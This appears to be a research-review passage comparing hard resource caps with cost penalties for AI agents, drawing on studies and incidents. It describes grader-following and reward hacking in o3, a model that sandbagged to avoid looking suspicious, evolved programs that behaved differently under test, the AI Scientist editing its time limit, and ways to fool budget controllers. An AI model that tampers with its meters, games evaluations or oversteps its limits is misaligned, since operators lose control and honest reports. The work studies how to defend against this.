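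The researchers tested versions of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 saved at different points in a capabilities training run that included no safety training. A late version broke the promise 87 percent of the time when it had learned that the grader rewards completion, and 9 percent when it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. For an early version, the rates were 40 and 24 percent. In 14 coding evaluations, the tendency to side with the grader also rose on average over the training run. In tests that set other parties, such as users and developers, against each other, the models' preferences changed comparatively little.

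The effect was larger in gpt-oss-120b, a model whose weights OpenAI has published. Beliefs about the grader shifted the original model's behaviour by an average of 33 percentage points, and the shift rose to 86 points in a version trained to cheat on tests.

This is evidence that training can produce a model that follows the measure even when it knows that its developers want something else. But the evaluations concerned coding style and honesty, not resource use, and the o3 versions had not had safety training. The rise during training also varied between evaluations. A model that aims for a low timer reading may still never tamper with the timer, if it has no access or if actually using less time is easier.

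However, the reply to the objection works only if the agent would leave the timer alone even when it has access to it. Højmark and colleagues warn that when developers train against misbehaviour, the model may only update its beliefs about what the grader rewards in particular settings. An agent penalized for stopping a timer during audits might learn which timers the auditors check. They cite Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos, which describes a model that gained unauthorized access to the correct answers and then deliberately submitted a worse solution, because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". An agent with access to its timer could similarly set it to a plausible reading instead of zero.

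Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, make a theoretical argument that applies beyond the timer. In their model, an agent divides limited effort among many aspects of a task, and the evaluation covers only some of them. A number λ between 0 and 1 measures how far the evaluation, rather than the operator's actual aims, drives the agent. The agent gives each aspect outside the evaluation 1 − λ times the weight the operator gives it. If λ is 0.5 and the operator meters time but not memory, the agent cares half as much about saving memory as the operator does, so it will use too much memory to save time, a displacement that requires no false reading.

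The proof assumes that λ is above zero, so it shows what follows if training does not give the agent exactly the operator's objective. The o3 results suggest that training can fall well short of that. The proof does not rule out an agent with exactly the operator's objective, whose λ would be zero.

The number of aspects to evaluate also grows quickly with the number of tools an agent has, because tools interact. Ten tools form 45 pairs and twenty form 190. Wang and Huang assume that a fixed share of pairs needs separate evaluation and that spending on evaluation grows more slowly than the number of pairs. Under these assumptions, the share of aspects that the evaluation covers falls toward zero. They also conjecture, with only a partial formal analysis, that sufficiently capable agents will move from exploiting gaps in an evaluation to degrading the evaluation itself. For a resource charge,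 that would be a move from displacement to tampering.

### Defining consumption

Even an agent that sincerely aims to use little computing needs a definition of what it has used. If the definition covers only the agent's own process, the agent can start another process whose computing goes uncounted. If it covers all computing that happens because of the agent, someone must work out how much would have happened without the agent. Researchers had the same difficulty when they tried to penalize agents for side effects (unnecessary disruption to the world).

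Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, prefer a penalty to a constraint for this purpose. A constraint against irreversible changes would stop an agent from making an omelette, however valuable the omelette, because it has to break eggs. With a penalty, the agent can break the eggs but will walk around a vase. At each step it receives

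task reward − β × d(current state, baseline state),

where d measures how far the world has moved from a baseline and β sets the price of moving it.

The *relative reachability* measure compares how easily the agent can reach each possible state of the world from the current state and from the baseline. A state's reachability is 1 if the agent is already there and falls toward 0 as the state takes more steps to reach. The charge is β times the average loss of reachability over all states, with gains counted as zero. If there are ten states and the agent's action lowers the reachability of one of them from 1 to 0, the charge is one tenth of β. A cruder measure depends only on whether the agent can get back to the baseline, so the charge is the same for breaking one vase as for breaking a hundred.

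The choice of baseline affects the agent's incentives. One candidate is the world as it would be if the agent had never acted. Krakovna and colleagues give an example in which a vase on a conveyor belt will fall off and break unless the agent removes it, and the agent earns a reward for doing so. The vase breaks in the baseline, so the agent incurs a charge for as long as the vase stays whole. After collecting the reward, the agent puts the vase back on the belt. They call this *offsetting*.

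A charge for computing could fail in the same way. Suppose an operator defines the delivery agent's consumption as the total processor time used in a data centre, minus what the total would have been without the agent. This definition covers any second process the agent starts there. But if the agent computes for five hours and cancels someone else's five-hour backup, its consumption by this definition is zero, and the meter shows this accurately without the agent having lied.

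A *stepwise* baseline avoids offsetting by comparing each action with doing nothing at that step. The data-centre charge would also have to give no credit for reductions, or the agent could still recover the charge for its own computing by cancelling the backup. A stepwise comparison can also miss delayed effects. If the agent schedules a job for midnight, the job has used no processor time when the comparison is made, and by midnight it is part of the baseline. The proposed remedy is to predict how the world would develop after the action and after inaction, and compare the two predictions over time.

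### Charging for what the agent could do

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, developed *attainable utility preservation*, which charges an agent for changing its ability to achieve a set of auxiliary goals. For an action a in state s, the basic penalty is the sum over those goals of

|Q(s, a) − Q(s, do nothing)|,

where Q is how well the agent could do on the goal from then on if it took that action first and pursued the goal as well as possible afterwards. They divide the sum by the agent's total ability after doing nothing and multiply by a price. The auxiliary goals need not resemble anything the designer wants. In their small simulated worlds, five randomly generated ones sufficed.

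A charge on ability applies to resources because processors and money help with many goals. It could apply as soon as the agent gains control of a thousand idle machines, whereas a charge on hours used would not apply until the agent ran them. Turner and colleagues wanted to avoid giving the agent reasons to "artificially reduce the measured penalty", and their agent passed a test for offsetting. But the simplest version of it disabled its own off-switch. They illustrate why with a single auxiliary goal, staying switched on. At the discount rate they used, staying on forever is worth 250 points. If the agent waits for one step, it can still disable the switch at the next, so waiting is worth 249. The charge for disabling the switch is therefore based on a difference of 1, even though the agent would be shut down if it left the switch alone.

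Stuart Armstrong, whose 2015 posts described agents that get round limits on computing by building other agents, later made a similar argument against these charges. In *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated*, a robot is rewarded when any robot presses a blue button. It is charged whenever an action changes how soon it could get a red button pressed, compared with doing nothing. The robot builds a second robot and programs it to stay still for two turns and then act freely. During construction, the first robot's fastest way to get the red button pressed is still to walk there itself, so its ability does not change and it incurs no charge. Once the second robot is active, the first does nothing for the rest of the episode. Because doing nothing is also the baseline, its charge is zero, whatever the second robot does.

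Longer predictions help in some cases. If they assume that the builder does nothing, the second robot cannot tell the predicted world from the real one, so it cannot behave well only in the prediction. The comparison then works much like one with a world in which the builder never acted. Under that baseline, the second robot must avoid pressing the red button, but it can become able to press it without adding to the charge. In return, the builder has to give up some control, because if it could order the second robot to the red button, the second robot's position would count toward the builder's own ability.

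The post concludes that a subagent mostly defeats the purpose of attainable utility preservation, which tries to limit an agent's power. Relative reachability fares better under the same baseline because it charges for losing options, and creating a subagent does not avoid that charge. The agent can also use the loophole without a subagent. Since the charge depends on what the agent could do later, the agent can reduce it by restricting its own future actions. For example, a robot that makes itself unable to turn while walking can pass close to the red button without becoming more able to press it.

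Readers disagreed about how serious this was. One traced the loophole to the term for doing nothing, but noted that deleting the term would give the agent a reason to keep people from becoming good at the auxiliary goals. That reader compared the problem to deciding who is responsible when a couple's son breaks a vase, and expected that a robust measure would need rules specific to its environment. Another replied that responsibility was a distraction and that simple measures already worked in complex environments. Another possible repair is to charge the agent for becoming better able to achieve its own main goal, since that is usually why it would seek power. But an agent that does nothing is still charged nothing, so a builder could still try to arrange its work to fit that exemption.

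This argument is weaker against a charge for hours used than against a charge for ability, because hours used are a fact about processors, whereas ability depends on what the agent would do in situations that may never arise. An operator who owns every machine the agent can reach could count all the hours used on them, by any program, and then only need to separate the agent's jobs from everyone else's. The agent's consumption is harder to define when it can hire outside services or persuade other people to run programs for it. Making the agent care about real consumption does not solve this problem, because the agent can meet the definition exactly and still cause more computing than the operator wanted.

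### The same distinction for caps

A metered cap depends on both a limit and a reading, so an agent can evade it by editing the limit or falsifying the reading. The operator could instead write the cap into the agent's objective, making a schedule worthless if the agent actually computed for more than three hours. The agent would then gain nothing by stopping the timer, as would also be true if it were charged for the hours it actually computed.

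But a timeout usually kills the process from outside and doesn't change the delivery agent's objective, which is to produce the cheapest schedule. Having the agent judge plans by its current objective removes its reason to edit its price, but not its reason to edit an external limit, because raising the limit still leads to a cheaper schedule.

A timeout imposed from outside the agent also has an advantage. If the agent can't reach the timer or the limit, the timeout works even when training has given the agent a goal that nobody intended, whereas a charge for real consumption works only if the agent has acquired the right goal. An operator who trusts the timer's isolation more than the results of training therefore has a reason to prefer the timeout.

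A cap is truly allocated, with no reading to falsify, only when it is the machine's physical limit, such as the memory installed in a computer. Many software limits resemble allocated caps but are metered. On a shared machine, the operating system may count the memory that each program uses and refuse requests above a set limit. An agent that gains control of the operating system could change the limit or the count, and then use memory that belongs to other programs.

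Even then, the cap's shadow price can be positive, and the agent gains from any substitute for memory. It might store intermediate results on disk, repeat calculations instead of remembering them, rent a second machine, or convince the operator that the task needs more memory. Some of these are good engineering that the operator may welcome. Training can also reinforce the others if they lead to better schedules, even though the reward has no term for memory.

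To keep the agent from obtaining more of the resource, the operator has to restrict its access to networks, money and other machines. These restrictions have to block every route the agent could use, whereas the memory limit itself needs no protection as long as nobody can add memory to the machine. Everitt and colleagues do not expect isolating or encrypting a reward process to keep working indefinitely as agents become more capable, and the same doubt applies to these restrictions.

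## Hard budgets and cost penalties compared when the meter is honest

While those restrictions hold, the agent cannot alter its meter, so an operator can choose between a cap and a penalty by comparing how well each controls spending and how much work the agent completes. In simulations with an honest meter, caps keep spending within a fixed total much more reliably than fixed prices do. This advantage shrinks or disappears when developers train the agent with either one and let it see its remaining budget.

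### Why a fixed price cannot guarantee a total

In *Green SARC*, Besanson (2026) simulated a stream of proposed agent actions with random costs and a fixed total budget. In one version, a program called a gate works as a metered cap, but checks each action before it runs. The gate forecasts the action's cost, adds a margin for forecasting error, and allows the action only if the sum fits within the remaining budget. In the other version, the agent takes an action if its value exceeds its cost multiplied by a price λ, which stays the same however little of the budget remains.

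At a low price, the agent spent 1.7 times the budget, and at a high price it left money unused. Besanson then chose the price at which average spending matched the budget. Spending still exceeded the budget in 91.5 percent of runs of the simulation, each with a different random seed. The gate never exceeded the budget and used 99.9 percent of it.

A price determines which actions are worth their expected cost, but their actual cost can differ. Suppose an agent has 200 dollars and receives 100 requests. Each costs either 1 or 3 dollars with equal probability, and the agent learns which only after doing the work. If the price is low enough that the agent accepts every request, it spends 200 dollars on average but goes over budget 46 percent of the time. A higher price that makes it refuse the ten least valuable requests reduces this to about 1 percent, but leaves 20 dollars unspent on average.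 To rule out overspending, the price would have to limit the agent to 66 requests, in case they all cost 3 dollars, and the agent would then spend only 132 dollars on average. A cap that refuses requests once less than 3 dollars remains also rules out overspending, but lets the agent keep working when costs turn out low.

In this example, a price that is right on average leads to overspending about half the time. Besanson's rate of 91.5 percent is much higher, so either the price was slightly too low or spending fell far below the budget in the few runs that stayed within it. Besanson reports neither the number of seeds nor the distribution of costs, so the exact figure is weak evidence about other settings. The comparison also favours the gate, which uses information that the penalty does not. An agent that raised its own price as the budget ran down would overspend less often.

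The gate's performance depends on good forecasts. On logs of real ChatGPT conversations, a margin meant to cover 95 percent of costs covered only about 92 percent, because it was based on the assumption that forecasting errors follow a bell curve. A margin calculated from the actual distribution of past errors came within half a percentage point of its target.

Keeping to a total can also leave work unfinished. In another of Besanson's simulations, agents planned for 400 products in about ten steps each. When the budget was a quarter of what uncontrolled agents would have used, the gate allowed 90 percent of attempted steps, but the agents completed the plan for only 49 percent of products. When the budget was half, they completed 97 percent. The penalty was close to all or nothing. Its price either let through nearly everything, which exceeded the budget on every seed, or let through only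 actions that used few resources, which left most plans incomplete. The gate also allows actions in the order they arrive, so it may use the budget on early actions of little value that a price would have blocked.

### A limit on insulin doses

A penalty set too low can also lead to much higher consumption. Mguni, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Multi-Timescale Interventions under Safety and Resource Constraints*, trained agents to control blood glucose in a simulated teenager with type 1 diabetes. Every five minutes for a day, the agent could give fast-acting insulin, slow-acting insulin or nothing. A hard budget allowed 40 interventions. The agent could see how many remained, and the simulation blocked any after the 40th.

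The researchers then replaced the hard budget with a penalty subtracted from the reward, with a weight of 0.1. Interventions rose from 40 to 82.6 a day, and the time glucose spent in the healthy range rose from 91.04 to 96.67 percent. Each additional percentage point took about 7.6 more interventions a day. Neither agent let glucose fall dangerously low.

The penalized agent also could not see a remaining budget, so some of its additional doses may have come from the missing information. A version with both the penalty and a visible count of doses used would separate the two effects. Mguni and colleagues also tried only one penalty weight and ran training once for each version. A higher weight might have brought the average close to 40, so the result shows only that this weight was too low.

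Even with an honest meter, the cost a budget limits can differ from the figure researchers report. Another agent in the same experiment averaged 43.4 interventions under the budget of 40 without violating it. Mguni and colleagues explain that the budget applies to a cost defined inside the simulation, while their results count every use of either type of insulin.

### Ten ways to train an agent to keep to a budget

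Lamb, Golinski and colleagues (2026), in *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints*, avoided the difference in information by showing every agent its total budget at the start and the remaining amount after each turn, whichever reward they used to train it. They trained two small language models, with 4 and 9 billion parameters, to carry out errands in simulated apps by writing code and to complete tasks in a grid world. Depending on the experiment, the budget limited tokens, calls to the apps, or turns.

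A successful task earns 1 point and a failed one earns 0, before any adjustment for resource use. The table shows how ten rewards treat a run that goes over budget. The last column gives each reward's average shortfall. This is how many percentage points its rate of success within budget falls below the best reward's rate at the same budget, averaged across eight combinations of model, environment and resource.

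| Family | Reward | What happens to a run that goes over budget | Average shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard boundary | Trunc | Stops at the limit | 7.56 |
| Hard boundary | Gate | Continues but earns 0 | 3.33 |
| Hard boundary | Gate-Neg | Continues but earns −1 | 6.00 |
| Pressure within budget | Linear-Cost | Pays a steady charge from the first unit, reaching 0.5 at the limit and 1 at twice the limit | 3.75 |
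| Pressure within budget | Sigmoid | Pays a charge that starts before the limit and rises fastest there | 4.31 |
| Graded overspend | Linear-Mag | Loses up to 0.5, in proportion to the excess | 14.01 |
| Graded overspend | Exp-Mag | Loses a growing share of the reward for success | 4.32 |
| Graded overspend | Sigmoid-Gate | Loses up to 1, along a curve that starts at the limit | 3.82 |
| Learned violation price | Rate | Loses an amount set during training, up to 1 | 7.46 |
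| Learned violation price | Dual | Loses an amount set during training, up to 0.5, and up to 0.5 more in proportion to the excess | 2.92 |

Dual came closest to the best result on average, while Sigmoid-Gate most often had the highest success rate at an individual budget. But the best rewards in the four families came within 1 point of each other, while the gaps within three of the families were more than 4 points. Gate is a hard cap as defined here because it voids the result of any run that goes over budget. Linear-Cost is the closest to a simple priced penalty. The two differ by only 0.42 points, which is too little to establish a winner when most comparisons rest on one training run. When the researchers repeated the Linear-Mag training, results at mid-range budgets varied by about ten points.

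The measure also favours caps, because a task completed slightly over budget earns no credit. An agent that uses more computing when a task is worth it does what a price is meant to encourage, but it scores the same as one that fails. Linear-Cost still comes very close to Gate on this measure, which is a point in favour of penalties.

Linear-Mag did worst. Like a price with an allowance, it applies no penalty up to the budget, and the penalty beyond that removes at most half the reward for success. An agent that succeeds using several times its budget still earns 0.5, more than it would earn by failing within budget.

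Stopping each training attempt at the limit also worked worse than letting it continue for no reward. Lamb and colleagues suggest that the agent learns more from the longer attempts. When another attempt at the same task succeeds within budget, training makes the whole overlong attempt less likely, including the steps after the limit. If the attempt stops at the limit, those steps never occur, so the agent can't learn from them. Longer attempts take more computing.

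Gate-Neg was usually best at keeping agents within budget when nothing stopped them from exceeding it, though it left more tasks unfinished than Gate did. No reward kept agents within budget every time, and Lamb and colleagues conclude that a strict budget still needs a cutoff when the agent is in use. Models trained only to complete tasks often went over budget even though they could see how much remained.

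Agents can still move work to something that an honest meter doesn't count. When the budget limited turns, an agent could call several apps at once and use only one turn. When trained with Gate, Sigmoid-Gate or Dual, the larger model made about 1.9 calls per turn under a budget of 10 turns and 1.5 to 1.6 under a budget of 32. When trained on task success alone, it made about one. The researchers wanted this saving, since they prompted every agent to combine calls. But if they had limited turns to reduce the load on the apps, combining calls would have been displacement.

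### Prices that adjust during training

An operator who knows the desired limit but not the price that would produce it can let training find the price. For Rate and Dual, the goal is that no more than 5 percent of runs at each budget go over. The price of going over starts at zero. After each batch of attempts, the training program measures the share p that went over and updates the price λ:

new λ = λ + β(p − 0.05), but never below zero.

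β sets how quickly the price moves. The price rises by 0.4β if 45 percent of runs go over budget and falls by 0.04β if 1 percent do. A price that enforces a constraint this way is called a *Lagrange multiplier*. If the price settles at a positive value below any maximum, exactly 5 percent of runs go over, and the multiplier is the shadow price of the 5 percent limit. Each budget has its own price because, with a single price, the agent could offset frequent overruns on tight budgets by staying within generous ones.

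An adjusted price works much like a cap, but it targets how often runs go over budget, so it can't guarantee that any particular run will stay within budget. Lamb and colleagues limit the price so that a success over budget never scores below a failure within it. Once the price reaches this maximum, more than 5 percent of runs may continue to go over. Without the maximum, the price would keep rising while too many runs went over, until no task was worth the charge. The price also stops adjusting when training ends, so it doesn't respond if the agent later receives harder tasks.

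Rate and Dual both adjust their prices, but Dual did much better. The training method compares each attempt with the average of eight attempts at the same task and budget. If all eight exceed the budget, Rate subtracts the same amount from each, and the price has no effect on what the agent learns. This can easily happen early in training, when budgets are tight and the agent is wasteful. Dual also charges for the size of the excess, so it can still favour the attempts that exceeded the budget by less.

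An adjusted price can also suppress useful spending. In a warehouse simulation, Mguni and colleagues gave agents a hard budget for orders and also charged some of the agents an adjusted price. With the same learning algorithm, agents met 98.6 percent of customer demand under the budget alone, but only 61.5 percent under both the budget and the price. Results with the price varied widely between training runs. The price applied to every order the agent proposed, including any that the budget would have blocked, so the experiment did not test replacing a cap with a price.

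Adjusting the price also has a drawback if the agent can tamper with its meter. In the earlier example of gradual tampering, a fixed price of 8 kept real use at 6 units even though the agent lowered the reading to 2. An operator who adjusts the price until the reading is 6 would see the reading of 2 and lower the price until it settled at 4. At that price the agent uses 8 units and hides 2, as it does under a cap of 6. If the agent breaks the meter so that it always reads zero, the price also falls to zero.

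### Misleading the gate from outside

None of these experiments lets an agent change its own meter. The simulated environment tracks resource use in the work of Mguni and Lamb and their colleagues, and Besanson uses simulated costs or replayed logs with no live agent. Their results therefore describe how caps and penalties perform once an operator has protected the meter.

Besanson tested attacks by someone who writes an agent's prompts and wants it to overspend. In one, the attacker declares that a request will use a cheap model when it will use an expensive one. The gate allowed every such request, and the real cost was 5.0 times the gate's upper estimate. It also allowed every prompt designed to make a model write eight times as much as usual, and those cost 3.8 times the estimate. A penalty based on the same forecasts would undercharge for these requests too, though Besanson did not test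 one.

Besanson proposes comparing forecasts with actual costs afterwards and revoking the attacker's access. In these tests, the attacker could not change the record of actual costs. If an agent could change that record as well, the operator would have no discrepancy to find.

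## Responses to hard limits in GenProg, Avida and the AI Scientist

Those experiments kept the meter out of the agents' reach. Researchers have not always managed that, and in three well-known cases from before 2025, programs got round a limit or tried to. Two come from digital evolution, in which a computer makes randomly altered copies of programs and keeps the ones that do best. The evolved programs got round the limits without planning to, because selection kept whichever ones happened to do so, as training can. In the third case, from 2024, a system built on language models tried to edit a time limit.

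### Programs that slept through a limit on processor time

GenProg repairs faulty software by evolution. It makes many altered copies of a program, runs each one against a set of tests, and makes more copies from those that pass the most. Random alterations can easily produce a program that never finishes, so in one project the researchers limited each program's processor time. GenProg then produced programs that slept forever. A sleeping program is idle, so it uses almost no processor time and never reaches the limit.

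Westley Weimer, one of GenProg's creators, mentioned these programs in a conference talk, *Advances in Automated Program Repair and a Call to Arms* (Weimer, 2013), and described the limit as a test for infinite loops. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2020), a collection of researchers' first-hand stories, also includes the story.

This is displacement from processor time to elapsed time. With a limit of, say, ten seconds of processor time, a program stuck in a loop reaches the limit after about ten seconds, while a sleeping program has used almost none of it after an hour. If the search waits for each program to finish, the sleeping one delays it longer. A limit on elapsed time would stop both, but it would also stop sound programs that ran slowly because the machine was busy.

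The sleeping programs are weaker evidence of slack-seeking than they may seem, because they did nothing with the extra time and a higher limit would not have helped them. At most, they gained by passing a check that a looping program fails. Lehman and colleagues do not report how these programs scored on the other tests, so it is unclear whether selection favoured them or random alteration kept producing them.

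Weimer advised checking, for every test, whether an empty program, an infinite loop or a program that always crashes could pass it. One of his examples is a test that only requires a program to finish within ten seconds. A program that crashes immediately passes without doing any work, which is an extreme case of the "worse output" response.

Limits can also miss a whole stage of the work. GenProg compiles each altered program before testing it, and some programs, such as programming language interpreters, run their own code during compilation. Weimer's team had prepared for infinite loops during the tests but not during compilation.

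In another GenProg experiment, programs earned points for matching correct outputs stored in text files. One program deleted the files, and because of how the researchers had written the test, every program then received a perfect score. The files did not measure resource use, but a timer shared by many agents has the same weakness, since one agent that breaks it makes the readings false for all of them.

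The memory limit held but led to a different problem. Some of GenProg's programs requested memory in an endless loop until the machine had none left. They couldn't get more than the machine had, but Linux responds to a shortage by killing a process, and it sometimes killed GenProg, which was running the search.

Evolved programs can exploit such a shortage. Lehman and colleagues describe a 1997 class competition at the University of Texas at Austin in which programs played five-in-a-row tic-tac-toe on an unlimited board. One evolved player won many games by opening with a move extremely far away. Its opponents enlarged their stored boards to include the move, ran out of memory, crashed and forfeited the match. An operator who runs several agents on one machine therefore needs a separate memory limit for each, and software usually enforces such limits by counting the memory each agent uses.

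### Organisms that stopped copying themselves during a test

Avida is a program in which small self-copying programs, called organisms, compete. Organisms that perform certain tasks run their code faster, and so copy themselves faster. Charles Ofria, one of Avida's developers, wanted to study how organisms evolve to withstand harmful mutations, without improvements in copying speed confusing the results. He had the system pause whenever a mutation occurred and measure the mutant's copying rate in a separate test environment. If the mutant copied itself faster than its parent, the system deleted the mutant.

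Ofria expected copying rates to stop improving, but after staying level for a while they began to rise. He discovered that the test environment always gave the organisms the same inputs, and that they had evolved to recognize those inputs and stop copying themselves during the test. Outside it, they reproduced faster than their ancestors.

The rule set a hard cap and deleted any mutant whose rate in the test exceeded its parent's. It did nothing to mutants whose rate was high only outside the test, and those left the most descendants. Selection therefore favoured any mutation that raised the real rate without raising the rate in the test.

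To keep the population slow, the test would have had to catch every mutant that replicated faster than the rest but got a low reading, because the descendants of a single one could take over. Suppose one organism in 10,000 is such a mutant, and its descendants multiply 20 percent faster than the rest in each round. After 51 rounds they outnumber all the others combined.

Ofria next gave the test environment the same random mix of inputs as the normal one, so organisms could no longer tell them apart. This helped, but copying rates kept rising. Some organisms now performed the tasks that sped them up only part of the time. An organism that performed a task half the time had a 50 percent chance of not performing it during the test. If it passed, it could then perform the task in the normal environment and copy itself faster.

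Repeating the test would have reduced this problem without solving it. An organism passes a test if it doesn't perform the task during it, so one that performs the task half the time passes ten independent tests about once in a thousand attempts. One that performs it a tenth of the time passes all ten about 35 percent of the time and keeps a tenth of the advantage. Even an advantage that small compounds after the organism has passed.

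Stopping all copying during the test was tampering, because the organisms changed the behaviour that the meter measured. Passing by chance fits the five responses less well, because the test correctly recorded a slow run that did not represent how the organism behaved afterwards. An agent whose resource use varies a lot from run to run can likewise pass a single trial under a cap even when the reading is accurate.

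Ofria finally succeeded by tracking copying rates along each line of descent and removing, as the experiment ran, any organism that would have copied itself faster than its ancestors. The rule still limited a measurement, but it now measured the behaviour that gave an organism its advantage, so an organism could lower the measurement only by copying itself more slowly. The equivalent for the delivery agent is a timer that runs during every job. An operator who times the agent only in a trial, and approves it because it used three hours, is repeating the arrangement that failed.

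*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a sequel to the earlier collection, connects the Avida story to language models that notice when someone is testing them. Its example is a 2024 test at Anthropic in which researchers hid a sentence about pizza toppings among documents on unrelated subjects. Claude 3 Opus found the sentence and added that someone might have inserted it to see whether it was paying attention. Dharna and colleagues acknowledge that this remark does not show the model exploiting anything. But a model that can recognize a test could use less computing in tests than elsewhere, if its training rewarded that. Dharna and colleagues also note that Avida's organisms evaded their test without any written reasoning, so reading an agent's reasoning may not reveal the same behaviour.

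### The time limit in the AI Scientist's code

The AI Scientist is a system that automates machine-learning research. Lu, Lu and colleagues (2024), who built it, report that it produced papers for less than 15 dollars each. A language model proposes an idea, uses a coding assistant called Aider to edit a short starting program to test it, runs the experiments and writes up the results. When an experiment fails or takes too long, the system sends the error back to Aider to fix, up to four times.

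When an experiment exceeded the time limit, the AI Scientist sometimes tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiment faster. This is the last of the five responses, changing the cap. Lu and colleagues called it creative but said that bypassing an experimenter's constraints could matter for AI safety.

Others described the edit more dramatically. Sakana AI wrote in its announcement about the system "modifying and launching its own execution script" to increase its chance of success. The blog post *Danger, AI Scientist, Danger* presented the edit as a deliberate removal of limits on computing, and as an example of the tendency to acquire resources, which Omohundro had predicted.

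A commenter on that post who had read the released code disagreed. In the released version, the time limit is in the program that runs the experiments, and the system apparently cannot edit that program. But a screenshot that Sakana AI published shows an edit to the experiment file, which the system was supposed to change. The timing code in the screenshot resembles code in the released experiment templates, but none of those templates contains a time limit. The commenter inferred that an earlier version had put the limit inside the experiment file. Nothing in the released prompts or code comments told the system to leave a time limit alone.

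Jimmy Koppel, quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *Sakana, Strawberry, and Scary AI*, raised the related objection that Aider shows a language model an error and asks for a fix, so the model unsurprisingly removes the time limit when the error is a timeout. Another commenter on *Danger, AI Scientist, Danger* compared the system to a junior engineer who misunderstands what a failing test is for and raises its timeout to make it pass.

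These objections are persuasive against the claim that the system broke out of a sandbox or knowingly disobeyed a rule, but they are a weaker reason to ignore the case. The commenter had to reconstruct the earlier code from a screenshot and a later release, whereas Lu and colleagues had run that code and describe the limit as one they imposed. The two accounts could both be right if the researchers meant the limit as a rule but put it in a file that the system could edit and never told the system that it was a rule.

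On that reading, the case still fits the argument against caps. The experiment could not finish within its time limit, and an error message identified the problem. A short edit would fix it, but making the experiment faster might have meant redesigning it.

The case does not show what the system would have done if its instructions had ruled out editing the limit, or if the limit had been harder to access. Lu and colleagues also do not report how often it extended the limit and how often it shortened the experiment.

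A charge for running time would have been just as easy to edit if it had been in the same file. But a slow experiment produces a larger bill under a charge, whereas it produces an error under a cap. The AI Scientist passed errors to a model with a request to fix them, so the error drew the model's attention to the limit. Operators who use such a repair loop should therefore keep the limit out of the files it can edit.

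Lu and colleagues report two other incidents that people often group with this one. In one run, the system wrote code that relaunched itself, and the number of running processes grew until someone intervened. In another, it saved a copy of its results at every training step and filled nearly a terabyte of storage. The commenter attributed the relaunching to a confusing prompt, which said that a command would run after each change, and attributed the storage use to waste. Neither incident involved getting round a cap. Lu and colleagues conclude that such a system needs strict isolation, including containers, restricted internet access and limits on storage.

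*CodeScientist* (2025), a later system for automated research, runs each experiment in a container that stops it after 7,200 seconds. The prompt states this limit and instructs the model, if experiments keep reaching it, to run them on less data and report doing so, rather than change what the experiments do. It also warns against a common error, writing code that fakes a procedure instead of carrying it out. Because the limit is outside the experiment, the model has less opportunity to edit it, but it can still save time by producing worse work, so the prompt also has to specify which savings are acceptable.

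### Agents that approve their own budgets

More recent evidence comes from Ramp's *Coding agents ignore their own budgets* (2026), in which GPT-5.4 worked on fixing software bugs with an initial budget of 50,000 tokens. When the budget ran out, the agent needed approval to continue, and without it the task ended incomplete. Ramp helps businesses manage their spending, so it has a commercial interest in the subject.

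Ramp first showed the agent a running count of its tokens and warned that it would fail the task if it exceeded its budget. In more than 14,000 messages from several families of models, the agents never mentioned the budget, and neither their token use nor their success rate changed noticeably. Ramp then told the agent that its score would fall as it used more tokens, which also made no observable difference. Ramp suggests that training had not rewarded the models for frugality. The agents that Lamb and colleagues trained under budgets, rather than merely told about them in a prompt, did learn to adjust their resource use.

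The agents could also call a tool to request more budget, but they never did in more than 5,000 turns. This is evidence against the argument that agents treat caps as obstacles, because asking was the easiest way past this cap and carried no apparent risk. However, the argument applies only to agents that take the cap into account, and these agents behaved as though it did not exist.

Ramp then made the agent choose between continuing and stopping when it reached the limit. The agent approved more budget for itself 97 percent of the time when the prompt treated approval as the default, and 79 percent of the time when the prompt presented the two options neutrally. The wording alone caused this 18-point difference, so the 97 percent figure partly measures a tendency to accept defaults.

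The agent changed the cap, but this was not tampering or evasion, because Ramp had asked it to decide. It also had a good reason to approve, since stopping meant failing its assigned task. One cannot say how many of its decisions were mistakes without knowing how many of the approved runs succeeded. The result does show that a cap the agent can raise on request will seldom stop it, even if the agent has shown no interest in raising it before.

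Ramp next gave the decision to a separate model, the controller, which saw the task and a summary of the agent's work so far. The controller scored 1 point for approving a run that would succeed, 0 for approving one that would fail, and half a point for refusing. It should therefore have approved whenever success was more likely than not. Ramp tested six models on 100 runs, half of which would succeed with more budget. In some tests the controller also saw a recommendation from "a colleague", which could be right or wrong.

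| Controller | Approved runs that would succeed | Approved runs that would fail | Correct decisions with good advice | Correct decisions with bad advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 62% | 50% | 98% | 6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 58% | 60% | 84% | 20% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 70% | 40% | 100% | 20% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 60% | 52% | 98% | 18% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 58% | 48% | 64% | 52% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 72% | 38% | 90% | 34% |

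The first two columns of percentages come from tests without advice. In those, GPT-5.4 approved runs that would fail slightly more often than promising ones, and even the best controller, Opus 4.7, approved more than a third of the failing runs. Ramp writes that four of the six models approved almost every time, but its figures show them approving about half to three-fifths of runs. When Ramp supplied each run's actual probability of success, all six models decided correctly every time, so their errors came from misjudging the state of the work, not from the arithmetic.

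Separating the controller from the agent therefore removes the agent's direct control over the cap, but the agent may still be able to influence the controller's decisions. If an agent could show most of these controllers a recommendation, it could obtain more tokens without altering the token counter. Ramp's design blocks the most obvious form of influence by withholding the agent's assessment of its progress from the controller. But the controller still receives a record of the files the agent changed and the tests and commands it ran, all of which the agent chooses.

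## GPU code generators rewarded for measured speed

GenProg's programs and the AI Scientist both hit a time limit. Developers who train language models to write fast code for graphics processors (GPUs, the chips that do most of the arithmetic in AI systems) instead reward shorter running times. The model receives a reference program and writes a replacement that should produce the same outputs sooner. An automated harness checks the outputs on test inputs, times both programs and rewards the model for the speedup. The reward depends on how long the model's code takes to run, not on how much computing the model uses to write it.

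### A reward that grows as the reading falls

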